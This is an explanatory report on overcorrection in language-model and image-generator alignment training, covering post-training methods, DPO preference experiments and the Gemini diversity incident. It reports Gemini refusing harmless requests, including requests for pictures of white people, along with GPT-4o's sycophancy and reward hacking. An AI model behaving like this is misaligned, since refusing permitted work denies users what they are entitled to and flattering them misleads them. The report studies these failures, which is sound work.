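# Overcorrection left behind by earlier rounds of alignment training

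## What is overcorrection, and which rounds of training can leave it behind?

Overcorrection is a correction that moves a behaviour of a language model or an image generator past its intended target. For example, the research institute Ai2 trained its open language model Tülu 3 on examples that reject the false premise in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that the finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

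Developers often correct their models with further training. A model's first training, largely on material from the web, leaves it with social stereotypes and other unwanted habits. The later training that removes these can add new faults, such as flattery, which can lead to another round. Researchers have no settled term for what an overcorrection leaves behind. This report uses "residue" to describe an effect of one round that remains after later rounds or appears in later models.

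### From base model to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, which its developer has trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because its training text contains both patterns. Post-training covers everything that turns this model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. SFT trains the model to imitate examples, which show that a behaviour should occur but, as Murray and colleagues point out, rarely show where it should stop.

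In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model on these choices to predict which answers people will like. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on a stored set of pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or new answers.

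*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on stored pairs as mostly reweighting answers the model could already give, which leaves any mistake missing from the pairs uncorrected. RLHF can correct the model's own mistakes because it scores what the model writes. But it also passes on any errors in the scoring, and a model can find answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking.

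GRPO is a method for the reinforcement learning (RL) step. The model writes several answers to one question, a scorer marks each, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a program that checks a sum or runs code. Developers call the rewards from such a program verifiable rewards.

Developers now chain these methods in long sequences. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document an Amazon recipe with eight stages: SFT, then RL on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. They put the rewards that are hardest to game first, so that the model spends less time training against a weak one. This order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters, so they compare each stage with the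 checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) from which it started. Some scores changed after the stage that targeted them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model's score fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 at the end, which could be noise. The rise on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over several turns, is harder to dismiss as noise. That score went from 55.8 after the instruction-following stage to 65.8 at the end, though no later stage listed the test among its targets.

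The training stages also have no standard order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their checkpoints, including OLMo 2, which goes from SFT to DPO to RL, and Apertus 1.5, which has RL before DPO and ends with another alignment stage. Training also continues after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, and often built an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them.

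Other layers sit outside the weights. An operator can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. Image products add more layers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists refusals by ChatGPT, blocklists, classifiers that screen prompts and finished images, and a step in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. Any of these can overcorrect, as training can, and a user can't tell which is responsible. The fixes differ, because an operator can delete a line from a system prompt in a minute without changing the weights.

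Safeguards outside the weights complicate testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights and different safeguards. Anthropic also found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. It addressed most of this by changing the system prompt on its website and left the fix in training for future releases. A test of the same weights without that prompt therefore doesn't show how the model behaves on the website. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts to their tests of Claude models, misplaced behaviours became much rarer but did not disappear.

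### Past the target

Judging whether a correction went too far requires a score b for the behaviour, measured before and after the correction, and a target t. The correction falls short if b moves towards t but doesn't reach it, and overshoots if b ends up past t.

In an invented example, a model marks school essays. A tester submits pairs of identical essays, one under a boy's name and one under a girl's. Let b be the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which the boy's copy gets the higher mark. The target for b is 50, and it starts at 64. If the developer's correction lowers b to 56, it has fallen short. If it lowers b to 41, the result is a reversal, because the model used to favour boys and now favours girls.

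Now suppose b is exactly 50, but training has taught the model to ignore gender wherever it comes up, so its comments on an essay about women's suffrage never mention women. This is an exaggeration, a habit that suits some cases but has spread to cases it does not suit. It does not show up in b because the tester never submitted such an essay. Finally, suppose the only change is that the model marks everyone more harshly. This is a side effect, because nobody was trying to change the model's severity and so there was no target to overshoot. Of these outcomes, only the reversal and the exaggeration are overcorrections.

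*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of removing stereotypes from language models. Its main test, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its opposite, and the ideal score is 50. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, began at 67.69. Further training on counter-stereotypical text lowered its score to 55.18, which left some of the bias in place. A method that edits the weights directly lowered it to 45.2, which reversed the bias, and also took 26 points off the model's general language ability score of 94. Whether a correction goes too far can also depend on the test. For gender alone, the counter-stereotypical training lowered the StereoSet score only from 75.29 to 69.05, but it lowered the score on a similar test, CrowS-Pairs, from 60.31 to 40.08, reversing the bias.

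An exact target also produces overshoots too small to matter. Liu and colleagues' own method left another model, Mistral 7B, at 49.92, which is technically past 50 but close enough to count as on target. The measure lacks a tolerance band. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the research on bias in image generators and found that much of it states an ideal and measures the distance to it without saying how close is close enough. With a band, a study can count how many results are close enough. In one study they cite, only 8 of 43 occupations came out within five per cent of actual US workforce figures.

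### Which target?

People disagree about where the centre of the band should be. The research that Smith and colleagues reviewed uses three main standards. Equal representation means giving every group the same share, regardless of its share in the real world. Proportional representation means matching the shares found in census or workforce data. Performance parity requires only that the system work equally well for each group. This last standard is close to what most people mean by equal treatment. For a text model, Liu and colleagues define equal treatment as giving a neutral word the same probability whichever group the sentence mentions.

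The same set of pictures can meet one of these standards and fail another. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) gives an example in which a language model, asked for the demographic make-up of doctors, answered 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Suppose (the rest is invented) that an image generator used to draw White doctors 80% of the time, and that after a correction it draws each of the four groups 25% of the time. The correction fully achieves equal representation. But if proportional representation is judged by the language model's figures, the share of White doctors was about 25 points too high and is now about 30 points too low, so the correction has reversed the bias and made the error larger. Equal treatment depends on whether a user who requests a Black doctor gets as good a picture as a user who requests a White one, regardless of either share.

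Nizam and Davis want whoever runs the system to declare a target in advance, so that others can measure the output against it. For skin tone, they square the gap between each group's observed and declared share and add up the results, so zero means a perfect match. This does not measure whether the target itself was a good choice, and Nizam and Davis do not try to settle which target is right.

A correction is an overcorrection only if it goes past the target its developers intended, even if critics think the target itself goes too far. In early trials of DALL·E 3, pictures of people came out mostly White, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to specify more varied people. The company described this as a conscious choice and conceded that the resulting mix might not match the population of any specific culture or region. Critics may be right to object to that policy,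 but it was not an overcorrection, because the system did what OpenAI intended. The same rewriting step did overcorrect when early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that were not human. OpenAI called this "over-grounding" and treated it as a defect. It is an exaggeration in the sense used above, as are the historically implausible people in the images that Google's Gemini produced in 2024.

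### What counts as residue

To call an odd behaviour a residue of an earlier correction, one needs an intervention that is known to have taken place, a behaviour of the sort it would produce, and evidence that connects the two. That evidence is usually missing. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users beyond what the evidence warrants) had dropped markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, while "wet blanket" answers, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones, had become slightly more common. The work on sycophancy may have caused the increase in wet blanket answers, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess without a test that isolates the effect of that work.

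A tester can find which stage of training introduced a behaviour by running the same evaluation on the checkpoints saved after each stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) does this for a bias towards harmless options in the OLMo 3 family. In the conversational models, the bias is flat through SFT and jumps at DPO. In the reasoning models, which go through the same sequence of stages, it stays near the base model's level throughout. The DPO data ranked chat answers for the conversational models and solutions to problems for the reasoning models, so the data seems a more likely cause than DPO itself.

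Comparing checkpoints gives good evidence of when overcorrection appeared but weaker evidence of why. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats comparisons between public checkpoints as observational because they do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's own effect from those it inherited. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by training models along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

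A more direct test is an ablation, in which the experimenter retrains the model without the suspected examples, or with more or fewer of them, and checks whether the behaviour changes. For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues varied the number of examples that reject false claims about inventors, and separately added examples that accept true ones. The model denied fewer true facts when they removed rejections or added acceptances. Their retraining did not include the full RL pipeline, so the ablation shows what caused the false denials but not whether they survive later training. The evidence that they do is the released model, which still denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod after both DPO and RL. Murray and colleagues also tracked other habits from SFT across Tülu 3's checkpoints. Later stages strengthened some and weakened others in ways they could not predict, but the habits generally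 did not disappear.

Ablations and checkpoint comparisons need training data or saved copies, which the developers of most commercial models don't release. Murray and colleagues found similar misfires in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, but could trace causes only in Tülu 3, whose data are public. For a closed model, the best available evidence of what caused a behavior is often the developer's own account. After GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Outsiders cannot repeat that analysis, and OpenAI presented it as an early assessment. It also explains how a new fault arose, but doesn't show that an old correction had persisted.

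## Why does a correction overshoot, and can later training undo it?

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, from October 2026, reports an experiment in which researchers gave an open model a preference of known strength, tried to remove it with a correction of known strength, and measured where the model ended up. The results point to two causes of overshooting. Training often moves a model's preferences further in one direction than the data lean. Some methods also shift the model relative to its existing preference, so the right amount of correction depends on how strong that preference is, which the developer may have misjudged.

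### How a small imbalance grows

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with different groups' answers. They compared two groups at a time: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. For Democrats and Republicans, that left 200 questions. They reworded 100 of these in 25 ways each, which gave 2,500 training examples, and held out the other 100 to test whether a preference would spread to new questions.

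They then made eleven versions of each training set. The questions stay the same, but the share that favours the first group's opinion, p, rises from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. In SFT, p is the share of examples that train the model to imitate the first group's answer. In DPO, every example pairs the two groups' answers, and p is the share in which the first group's is preferred. In GRPO, p is the probability that the scorer rewards the first group's answer each time a question comes up.

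The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each went through the five training paths listed earlier, all of which begin with SFT. In the main experiment, only the last stage used lopsided data, and any earlier stage used a balanced mixture.

To score a model, the researchers count the questions on which it gives the first group's answer (n₁) and those on which it gives the second group's (n₂). The agreement score is

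$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

so 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far the agreement score goes beyond the data. It is Agr(p) − p when p is above 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p is below 0.5.

For example, after SFT on data that were 60% Democratic, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72 on the questions covered by the training set. A model gets that score if it gives the Democratic answer to 72 out of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 28. The amplification is 0.72 − 0.60, or 12 points. With 40% Democratic data, the agreement score was 0.26, an amplification of 14 points in the Republican direction.

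All five paths amplified the imbalance on covered questions. The average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. The exception was Qwen on education, when GRPO came before DPO. The preference also spread to questions kept out of training, but it was weaker there, and the models usually ended up closer to balance than their data were.

Part of the amplification comes from scoring only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model learned a 60% mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question. Its most probable answer would always be the Democratic one, so its agreement score would be 1. When the researchers compared full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most of all under SFT, but it did not disappear. It also persisted when they mixed the opinion data with five times as many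 general-knowledge questions. A developer who wants to shift a model's opinions only slightly therefore can't rely on mildly lopsided data.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the agreement score roughly matched the share in the data. They still picked up whatever preference the data contained but no longer exaggerated it.

The order of the stages also mattered. Both paths used the same three methods, but across the three models and three pairs of groups, amplification averaged 12.9 points when DPO came last and 4.4 points when GRPO came last. The researchers suggest this is because DPO leaves a model very sure of its answers. If all eight answers that GRPO compares are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. DPO doesn't need varied answers because it trains on stored pairs.

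### Trying to remove a preference

For the removal experiment, the researchers first trained Llama with SFT on each of the eleven party mixtures separately, producing eleven models with agreement scores from 0.00 (entirely Republican) to 0.99 (almost entirely Democratic). They then trained each model further along the five paths. They used the model's original mixture in every stage before the last, and tried each of the eleven mixtures separately in the last stage. On the SFT path, the last stage was a second round of SFT. If only the last stage mattered, balanced data in that stage would bring every model to about 0.5.

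A second round of SFT came close to this. All eleven models crossed 0.5 when the final data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, no matter how extreme they were at the start.

DPO on balanced data left the models near their old preferences. The model that had seen only Republican answers was still Republican (a score below 0.4) when 60% of the final data were Democratic, neutral at 70%, and Democratic (above 0.6) at 80%. The model that had seen only Democratic answers was still Democratic when 60% of the final data were Republican and had become Republican at 70%, and none of the mixtures tested left it neutral.

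The entirely Republican model stayed Republican even when GRPO rewarded the Democratic answer every time. The likely reason is again a lack of variety, since a model that never gives the Democratic answer is never rewarded for it. GRPO did bring the most Democratic model back to neutral, but only when at least 80% of the rewards went to Republican answers.

The table shows these results alongside the amplification scores, which are averages over all three pairs of groups. The removal figures are for party alone.

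| Path | Average amplification, in points | Starting models, out of 11, that no final mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | None |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | At most 2 for each base model |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | At most 2 for each base model |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | Llama 4, Qwen 5, OLMo 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | Llama 3, Qwen 7, OLMo 0 |

The path with the least amplification, SFT then DPO then GRPO, was also one of the hardest to correct. This makes sense if the last stage has little effect on the model, because neither lopsided nor corrective data would then change it much.

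Cancelling an old preference with DPO may therefore require training on data that lean the other way, and how far they should lean depends on how strong the old preference is. For the entirely Republican Llama, 70% Democratic data were about right. But when Llama started out balanced, DPO on only 60% Democratic data raised its score to 0.75. A developer who overestimates a bias could therefore choose a mixture that reverses it.

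SFT avoids this problem, but it also amplifies imbalances in its training data, so the corrective data have to be close to balanced. It also changes more of the model. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on a series of different tasks and found that SFT typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as RL did. When they trained two different starting models on the same mixed SFT data, the weights of both moved in similar directions. This is consistent with SFT overriding the effects of earlier training, but it can override useful effects too. In one case, a round of SFT meant to restore lost skills cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 84.8 to 53.6.

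*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. Some of SFT's power to erase a preference may therefore come from these larger steps rather than from the method itself.

### Why DPO keeps the old preference

The formula for DPO gives another reason, which has nothing to do with step size. For a question x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

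$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how tightly training holds the model to a reference model, π_ref. When DPO follows another stage, the reference is a frozen copy of the model as that stage left it.

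Each probability in the formula is divided by the reference model's probability for the same answer. The loss therefore depends only on how much the model has changed since the DPO stage began. A model can lower its loss by making the preferred answer somewhat more likely than before, even if it still strongly favours the rejected one.

Now suppose that a share p of the pairs prefer the Democratic answer, D, to a question, and the rest prefer the Republican answer, R. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero shows where training would eventually settle:

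$$\frac{\pi(D)}{\pi(R)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. With balanced data the factor is 1, so the odds don't change. SFT has no reference model, and its loss is lowest when the model gives the Democratic answer a probability of p, whatever probability it started with.

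The formula also shows why it is hard to choose the right mixture. The experiment used a β of 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Take an invented model that favours the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1:

- With 60% Democratic data, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The model still favours the Republican answer by about 17 to 1.
- With two-thirds Democratic data, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The model is almost exactly balanced.
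- With 80% Democratic data, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The model now favours the Democratic answer by about 1,000 to 1.

The formula can't predict exact scores, because real training usually stops before it reaches this point and the starting odds differ between questions. But it matches the pattern the researchers saw in the entirely Republican Llama, which was still Republican at 60%, neutral at 70% and Democratic at 80%. The formula also helps explain amplification, because a model that starts with even odds would settle at 58 to 1 after training on data that lean only 60 to 40.

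GRPO's failures more likely have a different cause, the lack of variety in the model's answers. Developers often add a penalty to GRPO that keeps the model close to a reference model, but the researchers turned this off, so it can't explain the failures.

### What remains under a reversed preference

Two models can have the same agreement score but different histories. To see whether the history matters, the researchers took 297 versions of Llama and tried to push each one towards the group it agreed with less. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of a model's answers that switched to the other group's answer, counting only questions where it had first given its favoured group's answer.

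One method was to halve the change that the last training stage had made to the weights. Many answers went back if that stage had reversed the model's preference, but almost nothing changed if it had only confirmed an existing one. On two-stage paths, the flip rate was 0.59 for models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, 0.48 for those that had gone the other way, and 0.01 or less for those whose preference had stayed the same.

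The 0.59 rate combines very different results for the two methods: 0.94 when DPO had made the reversal and 0.38 when a second round of SFT had. Some flipping is expected, since half of a change may not be enough to move a model past the midpoint. Even so, a rate of 0.94 means that DPO had left the old preference almost intact underneath.

Developers sometimes shrink a stage's changes, such as when they merge models by averaging their weights. Wang and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from four successive stages, which leaves only a quarter of the last stage's change in place. The last stage had taught the model to follow instructions, and the merged model scored 74.6 on a test of that skill, down from 84.8. A merge like this could also bring back a preference that the last stage had corrected, though Wang and colleagues didn't test for that.

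Further training also exposed the old preference. The researchers gave each model 40 more examples with the less favoured group's answers. On three-stage paths, the flip rate was 0.83 for models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 0.62 for the reverse, compared with 0.25 for models that had been Republican throughout and 0.28 for those that had been Democratic throughout. The differences were smaller on two-stage paths.

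The opposite pattern appeared when the researchers told each model in a prompt to ignore its earlier instructions and pick the other group's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up Democratic, those that had started out neutral switched answers on 39% of questions, but those that had started out Republican switched on only 2%. Testing only with prompts would therefore make the reversed preference look more secure, even though a small change to the weights could undo it.

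It isn't clear how far these results apply to commercial models. The tested models were small, and the researchers planted the preferences and measured them with multiple-choice questions. The preferences may also have been shallower than real opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training data on the agreement score usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned which option numbers to choose. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how training methods affect an existing habit than about how a large model's social biases would respond to correction.

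### When one goal follows another

Most post-training is meant to add a new goal, not to reverse an earlier stage. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied this using datasets from ordinary alignment work. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained, with DPO on one goal and then another, and repeated the experiment with the order reversed.

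Two measures compare the model with the original Llama. The reward margin is zero if the model separates preferred from rejected answers as much as the original did, and positive if it separates them more. The relative accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the separation has grown. The original model scores 50% by definition, so a figure below 50% means that training made the model worse on most pairs, not that it did worse than random guessing.

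These are the results for helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward margins first and relative accuracy in brackets:

| Order | Goal | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | Harmless | 0.925 (67.0%) | 0.707 (61.4%) |
| Harmless, then helpful | Helpful | −0.508 (38.1%) | 0.283 (57.8%) |
| Helpful, then harmless | Helpful | 0.731 (66.1%) | 0.228 (55.4%) |
| Helpful, then harmless | Harmless | −0.362 (41.1%) | 0.609 (59.7%) |

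Whichever goal was trained first, accuracy on the other fell as a side effect, which is different from an overcorrection. Training for harmlessness first lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, and training for helpfulness first lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%.

The second stage repaired the damage but reduced performance on the first goal. Harmlessness lost 24% of its margin when helpfulness training followed, and helpfulness lost 69% when harmlessness training followed. Both goals still ended up better than in the original model. The model trained on harmlessness first did slightly better on both, but each order had only one run.

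Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the two goals contradict each other. The two datasets shared fewer than 1% of their prompts, and no pair of answers had opposite labels in the two. The second stage also pushed the weights in a direction almost exactly at right angles to the one that would have improved the first goal, so it was not pushing directly against that goal. The researchers think it more likely that the model drifted away from the first goal once it no longer saw examples of it. They call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the small set of added weights they had trained.

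Whether later training erodes earlier training depends on how strong the first preference is and how well the two goals fit together. With a dataset that had a much stronger safety signal, the margin for harmlessness rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after helpfulness training. When the goals were honesty and following instructions, training on either one improved both.

Averages can also hide losses. In the dataset with the strong safety signal, training for harmlessness after helpfulness nearly doubled the average helpfulness margin, from 0.62 to 1.23, even though relative accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

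### When the stages change places

One training stage can also affect how well the next one works. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). The study used Qwen3 4B as the student and Qwen3 14B as the teacher, and measured accuracy on seven math and science tests.

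A student trained with RL first had an accuracy of 38.5%, close to the teacher's 42.1%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%. A student given a short round of SFT instead of RL improved steadily under the same teacher, to about 35%. The RL-trained student became more like its teacher throughout distillation even as its accuracy fell, so the measure that training optimized did not show the decline.

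With distillation first and RL second, the student finished between 38.5% and 43.1%, at least ten points above its result in the opposite order. Each method's dataset also changed between the two orders, so the difference may not be due to order alone. The comparison of DPO and GRPO described above is cleaner because only the order of the last two stages changed. Acikgoz and colleagues measured problem-solving, not preferences or biases, so their results show that order can matter a great deal but not which order would best correct a bias.

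A later training stage can even bring back something that an earlier one appeared to erase. Wang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, then on using a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following instructions. Its score on a search test was 45.2 after the search stage, fell to 14.6 after the customer service stage, and rose to 33.5 after the last stage, which included no search training. Part of this rise probably did not come from the earlier search training, because a base model trained only to follow instructions scored 26.4 on the same test. The rest suggests that customer service training had suppressed some of the model's search skill without removing it. If preferences behave the same way, a bias could be undetectable right after a correction and return after a later round of training on something else.

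## What went wrong when image generators were tuned for diversity?

When users asked an early image generator for a surgeon or an engineer, it usually drew a man, most often a white one. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, to draw people in 20 occupations. Their prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", mentioned no gender. A classifier labelled 77% of the 2,000 people as men and 57% as white. On average, women's share of the pictures was 27 percentage points below their share of the same jobs in the US. For example, about 82% of US social workers are women, but only about 22% of the social workers in the pictures were.

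An earlier correction at OpenAI had made this kind of imbalance worse. Before training its 2022 generator DALL·E 2, the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. To test the filter, it trained two copies of an older generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the unfiltered copy drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the filtered copy drew almost only men. The filter had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, perhaps because the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts.

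OpenAI then gave extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had removed too often, which shrank both changes to about 1%. The two copies of GLIDE differed only in their data, so the experiment ties the added bias to the filter. That bias was a side effect of filtering rather than an overcorrection. The reweighting aimed only to match the unfiltered data, which still favoured men.

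### Adding diversity from outside the model

In July 2022 OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique meant to correct the remaining bias. It was "applied at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The wording suggests that the technique worked outside the image model's weights, but OpenAI didn't explain what it did. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It didn't report each group's share of the pictures or count the cases in which the change was a mistake. Such mistakes were likely, because a prompt for a pope or a Viking doesn't specify race or gender either, and the announcement mentions no exception for them.

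OpenAI disclosed more about DALL·E 3 in 2023. It tested several ways of having language models rewrite users' prompts and scored them on a scale that is meaningful only for comparing them. The original system prompt scored 60.8 and a tuned one scored 64.0. Adding a second round of rewriting raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the tuned system prompt alone to keep the product fast and simple, so its diversity rule at launch was a written instruction. The rewriting wrongly added people to some scenes. For example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings.

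The correction also seems to have fallen short elsewhere. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) reported that DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and white people 90% of the time for prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor". OpenAI doesn't say whether the rewriting instructions had changed since 2023. If they hadn't, the same rule made unwanted changes to prompts about potato kingdoms but still left most of the individuals in these images white and male.

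### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reports that the prompt "photo of a German soldier 1943" produced such soldiers.

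Gemini also refused each time Fox News reporters asked it for a picture of a white person, saying the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes", according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* (2024).

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February 2024. The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) named two failures. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Four days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

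The historical pictures came from tuning for diversity that made no exception for prompts where a range of people would be wrong. Raghavan gives someone walking a dog as an example of a prompt that calls for a range, since that could be anyone. A prompt for the Founding Fathers refers to particular people, but the tuning affected it too. A test that measured only how varied the pictures were would have scored the 1943 soldiers as an improvement.

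The refusals exaggerated a different habit, that of declining to draw demeaning racial stereotypes. That habit is reasonable, but Gemini applied the same objection to a plain request for a white person. Google's explanation also doesn't account for who was refused. General caution should block requests for every race equally, but critics complained that Gemini mainly refused to draw white people. If they were right, the refusals were also a reversal, because the system treated white people worse than others. Fox Business gave no comparable results for other groups, so its tests can't show whether the critics were right.

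### Which layer was responsible?

Gemini's mistakes can be left over from earlier alignment training only if Google trained the diversity rule into a model's weights, rather than writing it into a system prompt.

Raghavan wrote that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean changing either the model's weights or its instructions. NPR called the problem a "fine-tuning" error, which would normally imply a change to the weights. But OpenAI also used "tuning" for editing instructions when it described "tuning the system prompt" of DALL·E 3. The Decoder guessed that Google was rewriting prompts much as OpenAI did. None of these accounts offers direct evidence of which method Google used.

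Raghavan's post confirms that the feature used Google's Imagen 2 model, and that Google wanted its images to show a variety of people without historical errors. The post also describes the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying models. That separation is consistent with a rule applied outside the model's weights, although Google could also have trained a version of a model just for the app.

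The cause of the refusals is equally unclear. Caution that grew "over time" could have come from further training, new filters or new instructions. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) attribute the refusals to Google's efforts to recalibrate the system after the historical pictures, which would mean that one overcorrection led to another. But they cite Raghavan's post, which mentions no recalibration before the pause.

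To find which part of the system caused the problem, an auditor would need to see the prompts that reached Imagen 2 and test the same models without the app's instructions. Google's explanation included neither the prompts nor results from such a test. Gemini clearly overcorrected, but earlier alignment training is only a possible cause.

### Does diversity cost accuracy?

A few months after the incident, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces historical accuracy. The researchers couldn't test Gemini because its ability to generate pictures of people was still switched off, so they used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which are now old models.

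The test set has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o suggested the events and used Wikipedia to label which races or genders were present. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The models drew each group under three conditions: with no diversity instruction, with a request for people from diverse racial or gender groups, and with a statement that anyone could have the role regardless of race or gender. A classifier then sorted the faces, using seven categories for race.

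The accuracy score is the share of categories that a picture depicts correctly, either by including a group that was present or by leaving out one that was absent. The surplus is the number of groups shown minus the number present, divided by the number of categories. Suppose only white people took part in an event, but the picture shows white and Black people. Six of the seven racial categories are correct, so the accuracy is 86% and the surplus is one seventh, or 14%.

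These are the results for DALL·E 3 on race:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diverse groups | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Role open to anyone | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Diverse groups, with historical facts | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| Role open to anyone, with historical facts | 69.5% | 14.4% |

Even without an instruction, DALL·E 3 showed an average of 1.3 racial groups too many. Some of this error may come from the classifier, since each mislabelled face can add a group that isn't in the picture. The instructions raised the average to 2.0 and 2.2. Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy, falling from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%, depending on the instruction. The gender results are harder to trust, because one published row of figures for DALL·E 3 is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion.

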